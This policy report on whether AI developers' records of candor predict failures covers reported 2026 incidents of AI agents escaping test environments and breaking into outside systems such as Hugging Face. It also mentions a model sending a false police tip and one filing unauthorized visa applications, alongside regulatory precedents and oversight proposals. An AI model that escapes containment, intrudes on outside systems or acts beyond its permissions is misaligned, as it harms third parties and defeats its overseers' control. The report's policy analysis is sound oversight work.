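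The incidents Anthropic disclosed in July involved six test runs, according to CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*. GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions* reports that none of the three affected organizations noticed at the time, while the headline of Chan (2026), *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, gives the number as two. On either account, the affected organizations were a poor source of warnings.

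Shortly after OpenAI's announcement, KQED remarked that the silence of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others did not mean they had no such incidents. In early August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked a third party's system, according to a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026). Meta blamed a mistake by an outside testing company, much as Anthropic had. Google and xAI don't seem to have disclosed anything comparable. They may contain their models better, they may not have looked for incidents, or they may have found some and not disclosed them.

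Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public knows about these incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. That is true of Anthropic and Meta but only partly true of OpenAI, since the public already knew about the attack but not who the attacker was. Freedman runs an organization that promotes the remedy they recommend, independent verification of AI companies. Their main point is still hard to dispute, because no outside body had the power to find these incidents or make the companies report them.

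### Investigations and lawsuits

Governments have begun to ask for the missing information. In early August, 15 states jointly wrote to OpenAI about the attack in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026). Alabama opened an investigation later that month, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI said it would slow the development of its models while it overhauled its research systems. It also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

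California sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The complaint's title page cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. OpenAI had not responded when Johnson (2026) reported the suit in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*.

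According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, this is an admission, but the public has only the state's summary of it. An agent that briefly reached a forbidden website and one that broke into another company could both count as a loss of control. OpenAI had said in late July that its review had found nothing else as severe or as large in scale as the attack on Hugging Face, which could be true even if it lost control more than 80 times. The admission is also slightly at odds with the charge of stonewalling, since the state got the number from OpenAI.

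This is the most serious allegation of concealment against any of the five developers, because it concerns what a company told an authority that was entitled to ask. If a court confirms it, it will be in the same category as Cruise's false report. Florida had already sued OpenAI and Altman in June over a different product risk, according to Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*. The suit's claim that they concealed serious dangers of ChatGPT is also unproven.

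The federal government has acted too. Axios reported that the White House made its own reporting demand on October 9. In mid-October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and force it to change how it designs its models.

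Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that the FTC can act against a company that hides known dangers or makes inaccurate claims about its safeguards. But a subpoena is only a request for information, so it shouldn't count against either company. It becomes useful to a candor record later, when the authority can compare the company's answer to a specific question with whatever comes out afterward.

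### What the scorecards measure

The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine AI companies on 37 indicators of safety practice. Its grades for the five developers, next to what they disclosed over the following weeks, were:

| Developer | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Information sharing | Disclosed a break-in by its models in July or August 2026 |
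|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | B− | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C− | B− | None known |
| Meta | D+ | C− | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| xAI | F | D | F | D | None known |

The information-sharing grade measures something different from candor. Only one of its ten indicators concerns reporting serious incidents. Others cover whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models, answered the institute's own survey, and endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. A completely honest company could get a poor grade by refusing to sign statements. A company could also get a good grade while leaving a damaging test result out of a system card, because the experts relied on public material and the companies' survey answers and had no internal data to compare them with.

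The experts compared what some companies say with what they do. They concluded that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match the companies' commercial conduct and lobbying, and that stated commitments were therefore an unreliable guide to safety practice. This is a considered judgment from well-informed people, but it isn't a finding that anyone concealed anything.

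Studies of voluntary commitments have the same limitation. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they made in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, 11 companies scored zero. The researchers scored only what companies disclosed, so a company with excellent security that kept the details private would also have scored zero. Given what happened in July 2026, OpenAI's first place counts against using such scores as forecasts.

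The scorecards also disagree on who is most open. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on how much they disclose about building and distributing their models, gave IBM 95 points out of 100 in 2025 and xAI 14. IBM doesn't train frontier models, so it has less to lose by describing its own models.

### Has any of this forecast failures?

The institute's index is a reasonable test because the institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, seven weeks before OpenAI's announcement. If break-ins count as failures, the developers with better grades did worse. Three of the four developers with the best grades disclosed a break-in, while xAI, which had the worst grade, disclosed none.

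The link between good safety practices and reported break-ins doesn't show that the practices cause break-ins. Edmondson found the same pattern in hospitals, where the better units reported more errors. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching about 141,000 test transcripts, and a developer that didn't search would have missed them. The attack on Hugging Face is the only one of these incidents that an outsider detected as it happened, and one case isn't enough to rank five companies.

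Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, says that the first two announcements, made within nine days, do not establish an industry-wide pattern but do show that the risk is real.

Other measures of failure have their own problems. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides they blame on chatbots, but a company with hundreds of millions of users will face more lawsuits than a small one with the same rate of harm. Researchers could give every model the same safety tests, but models may behave better when they recognize a test. A catastrophe would be unambiguous, but none has happened. METR's October 2026 review found Anthropic's risk low mainly because its models lacked the ability to cause one, so a clean safety record might reflect the models' limits more than the company's honesty.

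Some entries in these records look like warnings in hindsight. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about whether OpenAI had enough safeguards against misalignment in a model that was good at hacking. Five months later, other OpenAI models with similar skills broke into Hugging Face. The Future of Life Institute also advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before models were widely used inside the company rather than afterward, and an internal model was behind most of the July attack.

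But OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the July test to measure its models' full abilities, so the safeguards at issue in February might have made no difference. The other three of the institute's four recommendations to OpenAI had little to do with July. The institute didn't warn Anthropic or Meta about their test environments, where their incidents happened. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems months before OpenAI's did, though Anthropic had no similar dispute on its record. An overseer who relied on the candor records would probably have watched OpenAI closely and overlooked Anthropic.

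In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a group of outsiders had been using Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. They reportedly got in with the credentials of someone who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that its own systems were affected. The break-ins disclosed in July also involved an outside testing partner. An overseer might have taken the Bloomberg report as a warning and checked Anthropic's contractors, but this was a security lapse that had nothing to do with candor.

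Even with a perfect measure of failure, there are too few developers for a convincing test. Suppose an overseer compares the five developers and one more, three of the six have bad candor records, and three of the six later have a serious failure. There are 20 ways to choose three developers from six, so if candor had no connection with failure, the three failures would still match the three bad records one time in 20. A perfect match is the best possible result for candor records, and it only just reaches the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance.

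Any less perfect result is almost no evidence that candor records predict failures. If two of the three developers with bad records fail, along with one that has a good record, a result at least that good would occur by chance half the time. Of the 20 possible sets of three developers, nine give that result and one gives the perfect result.

A real connection would also be easy to miss. If each of three developers with bad records had a 40% chance of a serious failure, and each of three with good records had a 20% chance, there would be only about a 3% chance (0.4³ × 0.8³) that all three in the first group failed and none in the second did.

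Choosing the measures after the failures are known makes a false result likely. An analyst who can pick from five kinds of candor lapse and four kinds of failure has 20 comparisons to try. If the comparisons were independent and each had a one-in-20 chance of a perfect match by luck, the chance of at least one such match would be 64%. An overseer who wants to test whether AI developers' candor records predict failures should therefore write down the records, the measure of failure and the prediction before the failures happen.

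Counting models instead of developers would enlarge the sample without adding much evidence. Six developers with five models each would give 30 models, but models from the same company share its managers, test environments and candor record, so the comparison would still depend on six companies.

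## How do regulators already act on a firm's record of honesty?

Regulators have to decide which firms to license, inspect and believe without proof that dishonest firms have more failures. Several American agencies have rules for acting on a firm's record of honesty. These rules differ in what triggers them, what consequences they impose and how a firm can end those consequences.

| System | Trigger | What follows | How a firm gets out |
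|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA Rule 4111, for brokerage firms | Far more disciplinary events than firms of similar size | A locked deposit, limits on the business, or both | It falls below the thresholds in a later year |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC), for broadcasters | Deceiving the agency, or carelessly giving it false information | A fine or the loss of a license | It shows that it has reformed, if it still has a license |
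| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), for nuclear plants | Incomplete or inaccurate information on a point that matters | A violation notice, a fine or an order | It corrects the information and whatever caused the error |
| FDA Application Integrity Policy, mainly for drug makers | Untrue statements or bribes that cast doubt on a firm's data | The FDA stops reviewing the firm's applications | It passes an outside audit and removes the people responsible |
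| Integrity test for federal contractors | An unsatisfactory record of integrity and business ethics | No new contracts, usually for up to three years | It waits, or persuades the government that it has changed |

FINRA's rule counts misconduct of many kinds, so it acts mainly on a compliance record. The other four depend wholly or partly on honesty.

### How Rule 4111 works

Rule 4111, in force since 2022, lets FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, act on a firm's pattern of past events. FINRA explained why it wanted the rule in *Regulatory Notice 19-17* (2019). It can bring an enforcement action only after a firm has broken a rule, and by then customers may have lost money. The firm can then spend years on appeals and leave the industry before it pays anyone.

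FINRA's *4111. Restricted Firm Obligations* sets out six categories:

1. Concluded cases against the firm's brokers in the past five years, including convictions, regulatory penalties and customer settlements of at least $15,000.
2. Pending investigations, charges and lawsuits against its brokers.
3. Brokers' departures from earlier employers after allegations, and those employers' internal reviews.
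4. Concluded cases against the firm itself.
5. Pending cases against the firm itself.
6. Brokers who spent at least a year at a firm that FINRA has expelled, and left it within the past five years.

FINRA divides each total by the number of brokers registered with the firm at any time in the past year. It then compares the result with the threshold for the firm's size band, one of seven. In the first category, a firm with 10 to 19 brokers reaches the threshold at 0.2 events per broker, and one with 500 or more reaches it at 0.1. The higher threshold for small firms reduces the problem GAO found in trucking, where a single violation could greatly change a small carrier's score.

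FINRA's thresholds don't change from year to year, so every brokerage firm could in principle stay below them. The trucking score, by contrast, is a ranking, and some carriers will always be at the bottom of it however safe the industry becomes.

FINRA flags a firm that reaches at least two thresholds and has at least two events in the first five categories. One of the thresholds must be for concluded cases or for brokers from expelled firms, so pending accusations alone are not enough. But a firm can be flagged for pending accusations plus brokers whose only mark is having worked for an expelled firm.

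### The yearly steps

Each year FINRA takes a firm's record as of June 1 and does the calculation at least 30 days later, to allow time for late filings. Staff then check whether each flagged firm poses a high risk. They can disregard events that duplicate one another or are unrelated to selling investments.

A firm flagged for the first time has 30 business days to get below the thresholds by dismissing brokers. FINRA's *Rule 4111 Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of a firm with ten brokers, four of whom have one concluded case each. Its rate is 0.4, twice the threshold. If it dismisses three of the four, the rate falls to 0.1, which is below the threshold. The firm can't rehire them for a year, but other firms can hire them immediately. Many of the dismissed advisers in Egan's study soon found new jobs in the industry, so the dismissals may just move the risk to other firms.

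If the firm is still over the thresholds, FINRA calculates a deposit and invites the firm to a meeting. The firm has to show either that FINRA counted the wrong events, or that it can't afford the deposit and that something less would protect investors. FINRA decides within 30 days. A firm that appeals to a hearing officer must still deposit part of the money while it waits.

The deposit stays in an account the firm can't withdraw from without FINRA's consent. FINRA can also limit new customer accounts or products, or require an outside audit. These conditions end if the firm isn't restricted the following year, and FINRA will then normally release the deposit unless customers still have unresolved claims.

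### How large the deposit is

The rule lists factors for FINRA to consider but gives no formula. FINRA's staff developed one, which became public through the hearing decision in *Department of Enforcement v. Reid & Rudiger LLC* (2026). Reid & Rudiger was a New York firm with about 300 customers.

The regulator's staff first set a range for the deposit, from 5% of the firm's average quarterly pay bill ($23,348) to 10% of its average quarterly revenue ($75,667). An analyst then scored the firm from 1 to 3 on whether its staff's disciplinary histories had improved, whether its supervision was adequate, and how its recent inspections had gone. The firm's total was 8 on a scale of 3 to 9, which put the deposit five-sixths of the way up the range, at $66,947.

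Finally, staff doubled the figure because customers had pending claims of about $6.1 million, far more than either the firm's spare capital or half its quarterly revenue. They rounded the result down to a deposit of $133,000, which is less than a fifth of one quarter's revenue and about 2% of the claims. FINRA says it aims for a deposit large enough to change a firm's behavior without putting it out of business.

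### FINRA's evidence that the past predicts the future

In the 2019 notice, FINRA tested its proposed criteria on past data. The criteria would have flagged between 60 and 98 firms a year from 2013 to 2018, or about 2% of all firms. The 89 firms flagged for 2013 had 1,859 new events between 2014 and 2018, about 21 each. Per broker, this was 6.3 times the rate at other firms of the same size. Across all the years tested, the flagged firms had roughly six to nine times as many new events as other firms.

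That is a much stronger result than Kedia and colleagues found for companies in general, but FINRA was using brokerage misconduct to predict more brokerage misconduct. The new events were of the same kinds as the old ones and included pending investigations as well as proven offenses. FINRA watches firms with bad records more closely, so detection bias probably explains part of the gap. FINRA also seems to have tested the criteria on the same years it used to develop them, which usually makes a forecast look more accurate than it is.

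FINRA tested a proposed rule that counted brokers who had ever worked at an expelled firm. A firm with 51 to 150 brokers reached the threshold if these brokers made up 25% of its staff. The final rule counts only brokers who recently spent at least a year at an expelled firm, and its threshold for firms of that size is 3%. The test therefore supports the general idea better than it supports the sixth category.

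FINRA acknowledged that some dangerous firms would escape because they were new or good at avoiding detection. Others might stay just below the thresholds or fail to report events. FINRA considered copying a Canadian rule that gave the regulator discretion to impose conditions on any firm with serious, persistent problems. That rule would have been harder to evade, but firms would also have found it harder to predict whether they would face conditions.

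### How many firms FINRA has restricted

FINRA seems to have designated no firms as restricted in the first two years it could do so. The SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change to Amend FINRA Rule 8312* (2023) lets FINRA show a firm's restricted status on BrokerCheck, its public database. SLCG Economic Consulting, which often provides expert witnesses for investors suing brokers, searched the BrokerCheck entries of nearly 3,400 active firms and 12,500 inactive ones and found no restricted firms, according to *Despite Rule Change, Finra's BrokerCheck Tags No Restricted Firms* (Rozen, 2024). FINRA declined to say whether there were any.

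Some firms had escaped by dismissing brokers after FINRA wrote to them in 2022. Lawyers for investors blamed FINRA for moving too slowly. Both explanations could be right, and SLCG's search can't distinguish them.

At least two designations followed in February 2026. FINRA's *Office of Hearing Officers’ Decisions and Orders* lists two decisions about restricted firms between April and October 2026. A firm that accepted its designation without a hearing would not be listed, so the true number may be higher. Two is far fewer than the 60 to 98 firms a year that FINRA expected to flag, although FINRA always meant the later steps to reduce that number.

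The first designation came too late to do much good. FINRA had been investigating Reid & Rudiger since 2020, and in August 2024 it told four of the firm's staff that it planned to charge them with excessive trading in customers' accounts or failing to supervise it. FINRA restricted the firm 18 months later. The firm stopped operating in April 2026, and FINRA expelled it on June 17 under a settlement, according to *FINRA boots small New York B-D from industry over churning* (Kelly, 2026). The hearing officer upheld the restriction on June 29.

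The second case shows how a numerical system can go wrong. FINRA restricted Spartan Capital, which had 110 brokers in the period FINRA counted, and set a deposit of $1,851,000. In FINRA's *Department of Enforcement v. Spartan Capital Securities, LLC* (2026), a hearing officer found some compelling evidence for these measures but sent the case back in July because FINRA had not shown that it followed the rule.

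FINRA's software listed a 2015 award as unpaid, although Spartan had paid it in 2017. It also recorded a customer's claim as $5 million, when the part that counted appeared to be closer to $2 million. Correcting these two errors would not have changed the deposit, because the total claims would still have been nearly twice the level at which FINRA doubles it. An analyst testified that "we were told as analysts to trust that tool in the background". He had also marked Spartan down for 89 investigations without reading the details of each one. Staff had refused to show Spartan the formula, so the firm couldn't check or dispute the inputs.

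The hearing officer also questioned how staff had decided which events were sales-related. Some events were accusations that brokers had deliberately left customer disputes off their public records or had been slow to give FINRA information. The analyst counted these because they could deceive investors. They are closer to a lack of candor than almost anything else in the file, but the rule has no category for them, so he had to treat them as sales misconduct.

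In November 2026, FINRA penalized Spartan $3.18 million and suspended its owner for two years (Kelly, 2026, *FINRA penalizes Spartan Capital $3.18 million, charges pre-IPO fraud, Reg BI violations*). The regulator evidently had reason to worry about the firm. But the penalty is weak evidence that the score can forecast, because the penalty may have come from cases that were already pending when FINRA calculated the score.

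### Broadcasters who deceive the FCC

The FCC distinguishes misrepresentation, a false statement made with intent to deceive, from lack of candor, which is concealment or evasion with the same intent. Since 2003 its rules have also covered false written statements that the company had no reasonable basis for believing.

The principle goes back to a 1946 Supreme Court case about WOKO, a radio station in Albany, New York. For about 12 years the station hid that a network executive and his wife owned 24% of its shares, and the FCC refused to renew its license. WOKO objected that the FCC had never found that knowing the truth would have changed its actions. The Court rejected this argument, writing that "the fact of concealment may be more significant than the facts concealed".

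RKO General lost far more when the FCC refused in 1980 to renew its licenses for television stations in Boston, New York and Los Angeles. The agency cited misconduct by RKO's parent company, General Tire, as well as improper trade deals, inaccurate financial reports and a lack of candor. A federal appeals court ruled in 1981 that only the lack of candor could support the decision. While the FCC was considering the Boston license, RKO had failed to tell it about an SEC investigation of General Tire and what that investigation was finding.

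The court reasoned that the FCC has too many applicants to investigate each one the way a litigant investigates an opponent, so applicants have a duty to volunteer the facts the FCC needs. RKO lost the Boston station in 1982. The court sent the other two cases back to the FCC because the concealment had occurred in the Boston proceeding.

In 1987, an FCC judge found RKO unfit to hold its remaining licenses because of further dishonesty, including false bills to advertisers. RKO then sold its stations under settlements with rival applicants. The case is an example of dishonesty persisting in one company. The FCC's findings were mostly about that dishonesty, and nobody had shown that RKO's programs or transmitters were worse than anyone else's.

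In 1986, the FCC narrowed its review of companies' past conduct to focus mainly on misconduct that suggests a company won't be truthful with it or won't follow its rules. It generally ignores misconduct more than ten years old. It also considers whether the same managers are still in charge and what the company has done to reform.

### Nuclear plants and the rule on complete information

Since 1988, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has required the information that nuclear companies give it to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". A company that discovers something with significant implications for public safety must report it within two working days. An honest mistake can break this rule, but the NRC treats deliberate violations, such as concealment, as more serious and punishes them more heavily.

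The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shows why the NRC needs such a rule. In 2001, the agency worried about cracks in the lids of similar reactors and considered ordering the plant to shut down by the end of the year. The operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear, assured the NRC that its past inspections had been adequate, and the NRC let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the high-pressure water.

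The NRC fined the company $5.45 million in 2005 for operating with the leak and giving the agency inaccurate information, among other violations. In a 2006 settlement, the company admitted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC, and it paid another $28 million. The plant had restarted in 2004, after repairs and two years of close supervision. Regulators are less likely to remove a nuclear operator for good because a plant, unlike a television channel, can't simply go to a rival applicant.

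### Drug makers whose data the FDA can't trust

The FDA adopted its Application Integrity Policy in 1991, after some makers of generic drugs had bribed its staff or submitted false data. If a company's conduct raises a significant question about its data, the FDA stops evaluating the affected applications until it can establish which data are reliable. To be released from the policy, the company has to cooperate with investigators, identify everyone involved in the misconduct and remove them from positions of authority over the data. It also has to arrange a credible review of its past applications, usually with outside auditors, and follow a plan to prevent a repeat.

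In February 2009, the FDA applied the policy to the Indian company Ranbaxy's factory in Paonta Sahib, saying the factory had falsified data and test results in drug applications. A former employee, Dinesh Thakur, had alerted the agency in 2005. The FDA also said it had found no health risks from Ranbaxy drugs already on the market and told patients to keep taking them.

The FDA had no evidence that the drugs from Ranbaxy's factory were harmful, but it could no longer use the factory's data to show that new ones were safe and effective. In 2013, Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to selling adulterated drugs and making false statements to the FDA, and the company agreed to pay $500 million in total.

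In November 2012, after its dishonesty had become public, Ranbaxy recalled 41 lots of its generic version of the cholesterol drug Lipitor because some might contain tiny glass particles. As in the Boeing door plug case, an inspector who knew about the earlier deception would not have known to look for this fault.

### Government contractors

Before an American agency awards a contract, it must decide that the company is responsible, and one requirement is a satisfactory record of integrity and business ethics. Agencies can also exclude a company from new federal contracts, but only to protect the government, not to punish the company. A company can therefore argue against exclusion on the grounds that it has replaced the managers involved in the misconduct or fixed its controls.

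Since 2008, the government has been able to exclude a contractor whose leaders knowingly fail to report credible evidence of certain crimes, false claims or significant overpayments connected with a contract. This failure is a ground for exclusion separate from the original misconduct. When officials decide whether to exclude a company for the misconduct itself, they count prompt disclosure in its favor.

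The Environmental Protection Agency suspended BP from new federal contracts in November 2012, citing a "lack of business integrity" over the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. BP had just agreed to plead guilty to manslaughter and to obstructing Congress over how fast the oil was leaking. The suspension ended in March 2014, when BP agreed to five years of ethics and safety requirements, with an independent auditor checking its compliance.

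### Two reasons for acting on dishonesty

One reason to act against a dishonest firm is that its dishonesty may predict harm. FINRA makes this kind of argument about misconduct in general and has data to support it. The evidence linking concealment to product failure is mostly a few cases, and in most of them the known deception was about something other than what later failed.

The second reason is that a regulator that relies on a firm's data can't do its job if it can't trust the firm. This reason can hold even if dishonest firms' products are as safe as everyone else's. California's motor vehicle department gave both kinds of reason when it suspended Cruise's driverless cars.

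An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that 10% of new products are unsafe, and that an honest test catches 90% of the unsafe ones and never fails a safe one. If the regulator fully trusts the firm, a report that the product passed lowers the estimated risk from 10% to about 1%. If there is a 50% chance that the firm would report a pass whatever the test found, the same report lowers the estimate only to about 6%. If the firm is certain to report a pass whatever the test found, the estimate stays at 10%.

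In this example, the regulator would be approving the dishonest firm's products on much weaker evidence, even though they are no more dangerous than average. If the regulator requires a risk below 2%, it should approve the trusted firm's product and refuse the other firm's until an independent party repeats the test.

This reason matters less where the regulator can test the product itself, as Japan's transport ministry did after Daihatsu's cheating. It also justifies distrust only of information that the firm could have falsified. If one laboratory made up its results, the regulator may need to recheck that laboratory's work, but it has weaker grounds for rejecting data from an independent one. The FDA applied this logic when it limited its policy to one Ranbaxy factory instead of the whole company.

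A regulator's reason for acting should also determine the remedy. If dishonesty predicts harm, it makes sense to limit what the firm can sell, even when its latest data are genuine. If the problem is that nobody can believe the firm's data, an outside audit addresses it directly, while a fine or a deposit doesn't make old test results more reliable. The problem of unbelievable data applies strongly to frontier AI developers, because they hold most of the evidence about their own models.

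### Inspecting past violators more often

Economists have found another reason to treat firms with bad records more harshly, and it holds even if those records have no predictive value. In *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988), Winston Harrington tried to explain why many American companies obeyed environmental rules even though inspections were rare and fines were small.

Suppose obeying a rule costs a firm $10,000 a year and the largest possible fine for breaking it is $20,000. If the regulator inspects a random 16% of firms each year, the expected fine is at most $3,200, so a firm that cares only about money will break the rule.

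Now suppose the regulator divides the firms into two groups. It inspects 10% of the first group each year and moves violators into the second group instead of fining them. It inspects 40% of the second group each year and fines violators the full $20,000. A firm in the second group returns to the first when it passes an inspection.

The expected fine in the second group is $8,000, which is still less than the $10,000 cost of obeying. But a firm that obeys also has a 40% chance of returning to the first group. If money next year is worth 90% as much to the firm as money now, returning is worth about $18,000 when it happens, so the chance of it is worth about $6,500 today. Together, the avoided fine and the chance of returning are worth about $14,500, which is more than the cost of obeying.

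In the long run, about a fifth of firms are in the second group at any time, and all of them obey the rule. The regulator carries out no more inspections than before and collects no fines. The other four-fifths still break the rule, but no firm would have obeyed it under random inspections.

The firms in this example are all identical, and those in the second group are there because an inspector happened to visit, so their records aren't evidence of their character. The system works because firms want to leave the second group. Rule 4111 may have had a similar effect before FINRA restricted anyone. A lawyer for brokerage firms told Rozen that most of his clients had done everything they could to stay well below the thresholds.

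Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer estimated the size of this effect in *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020), a study of how the EPA enforces air pollution rules. The EPA labels plants with serious or repeated violations "high priority violators" and subjects them to closer scrutiny and larger fines until they resolve their violations. The economists used plants' past decisions to estimate how much the plants disliked fines, the label and the cost of new pollution controls, then simulated what plants would do if the EPA stopped treating repeat offenders more harshly.

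Pollution damage rose by 164%, a large effect given that total fines were held constant. This result comes from a simulation rather than an experiment, and it depends on plants thinking ahead about how the EPA will treat them. It also covers violations in general, so it doesn't show that the EPA should watch dishonest firms more closely than other offenders.

In Harrington's model, an inspection always reveals whether a firm has complied. But when a regulator learns of violations mainly from the firms themselves, treating a bad record more harshly also gives firms a stronger reason not to report them.

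## How could AI oversight use candor records without discouraging disclosure?

An overseer of frontier AI learns about most incidents from the developers that had them. If it punishes developers for what they report, they may soon report less. This risk depends on how the overseer uses candor records, because some uses would barely affect an honest developer, while others could cost it billions of dollars.

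| Possible use | Cost if the developer is honest | Evidence the overseer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to inspect | Some staff time | A credible allegation or a run of late reports |
| Asking for more proof | Extra work for the developer | A disclosure violation or a well-documented allegation |
| Discounting the developer's own test results | Repeated tests and some delay | A real chance that the developer would misreport this kind of result |
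| Requiring resident evaluators | Months of disruption and a risk of leaks | Proven or admitted concealment, or violations by several teams |
| Refusing permission to release a model | Lost sales, and lost benefits to users | Proven or admitted concealment about this model or its safeguards, with no independent evidence to fill the gap |

### How much evidence each use needs

Inspections need the least evidence. If an inspection costs $200,000 and finding a serious hidden fault early saves $5 million, the inspection is worthwhile when it has more than a 4% chance of finding one, so one believable complaint from a former employee could justify it. The overseer should still choose some inspections at random. Otherwise, developers with bad records will collect more entries simply because inspectors visit them more, while nobody checks the rest.

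An overseer that wants more proof can request the transcripts behind a claim, or a list of every test the developer ran, including those left out of the system card. Some developers publish a model spec, a document describing how they intend their models to behave. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Alan Chan of the research group GovAI wants these developers to describe both how they planned to make a model follow its spec and what they actually did. Plans change quickly in AI, so an overseer should expect some gap between the two, but a gap without a good explanation may mean the developer didn't try very hard. Chan also thinks a developer's track record can help outsiders judge whether an incident is isolated or part of a wider problem. The overseer should make its requests on a regular schedule, since staff who are rushing to release a model will answer them badly.

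Even a small chance of misreporting can be enough reason to discount a developer's test results. In the earlier example, 10% of products were unsafe and an honest test caught 90% of the unsafe ones. If the regulator accepts at most a 2% risk, the developer's own report of a pass is no longer good enough once there is about a one in ten chance that the developer would report a pass whatever the test found. A proven omission from a past test report could easily raise suspicion to that level. A harsh severance agreement probably wouldn't, because it has little to do with test results.

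Resident evaluators work inside a company, where they can see confidential research and talk to staff. If only developers with bad records had to accept them, developers would have another reason to hide their mistakes. It would be better to place some evaluators at every frontier developer and use its record to decide how many it gets and how much they can see.

A candor record alone can almost never justify keeping a model off the market. With the likelihood ratio of 2 used earlier, a known concealment raises a one-in-1,000 risk of catastrophe to about two in 1,000. If two in 1,000 is too high, one in 1,000 probably is too, and the overseer should worry about every developer's models. Refusing approval makes more sense when the developer has concealed something about the model under review and nobody else can test it. The overseer then lacks the evidence it needs to approve the model, even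 if the model is safe.

The proposals now in Washington would block models for the danger they pose, not for their developers' dishonesty. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that a confidential draft bill from Anthropic, obtained by Politico, would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. An overseer could apply such a rule without consulting a candor record, but would still need to know how far to trust the developer's own damage estimate.

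### Two developers with the same safety report

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, submit identical safety reports for new models of similar ability. Each developer states that the model passed its tests for sabotage, that software monitors all use of the model inside the company, and that the company knows of no incidents it hasn't reported.

In January, AI agents at each company escaped from a test environment and broke into an outsider's server. Alder discovered its incident on a Monday and told the regulator that Thursday. Birch discovered its own the same week, but its managers decided to say nothing. Birch admitted what it had done only after a contractor exposed the incident in August.

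A statement that there were no other serious incidents is now much better evidence from Alder than from Birch. Suppose 20% of developers had another serious incident during the year, and Alder would report one 90% of the time and Birch 30%. If both say they had no others, the chance of an undisclosed incident is about 2% at Alder (0.02/0.82) and 15% at Birch (0.14/0.94).

| Part of the review | Alder | Birch |
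|---|---|---|
| The January break-in | Must show that it has fixed the test environment | The same |
| Sabotage tests | The overseer reads a sample of transcripts | An outside evaluator repeats the tests |
| Monitoring | The overseer checks a sample of logs | The evaluator gets direct access to the logs |
| Other incidents | An executive signs a statement | The evaluator searches the transcripts and interviews staff in private |
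| The following year | Ordinary inspections | A resident evaluator, then a fresh decision |

The overseer treats the break-ins alike because they were equally serious. It also doesn't assume that Birch's model is more dangerous. If the outside evaluator confirms everything in the report, Birch can release its model too, perhaps a month or two after Alder. Birch returns to ordinary inspections if a year of checks finds no new omissions and the managers who hid the incident no longer control what the company reports.

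The overseer can take all these steps only because Birch admitted the concealment. If the evidence were an anonymous tip, the overseer should inspect Birch and ask for the logs, but the other steps would have to wait.

In a real incident, slow detection can look like slow disclosure. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticized a delay of about two months, but most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. An overseer should therefore measure the time before discovery separately from the time between discovery and disclosure, since only a delay after discovery is a failure of candor.

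If only the second stage counted, a developer could protect its candor record by never looking for incidents. The overseer can prevent this by requiring developers to keep logs and search them regularly, and by treating failure to do so as a separate violation. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends that regulators specify what data developers must preserve.

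### Making early reports worthwhile

In October, Anthropic also disclosed that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website after a practice version failed to load. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Hoefer recounts that Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government, though it could perhaps have kept quiet. A company deciding whether to disclose has to weigh the benefits of candor against bad publicity, new demands from officials and the risk of lawsuits. Hoefer points out that the details that make a report useful, such as what engineers knew and which safeguards failed, are also what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want.

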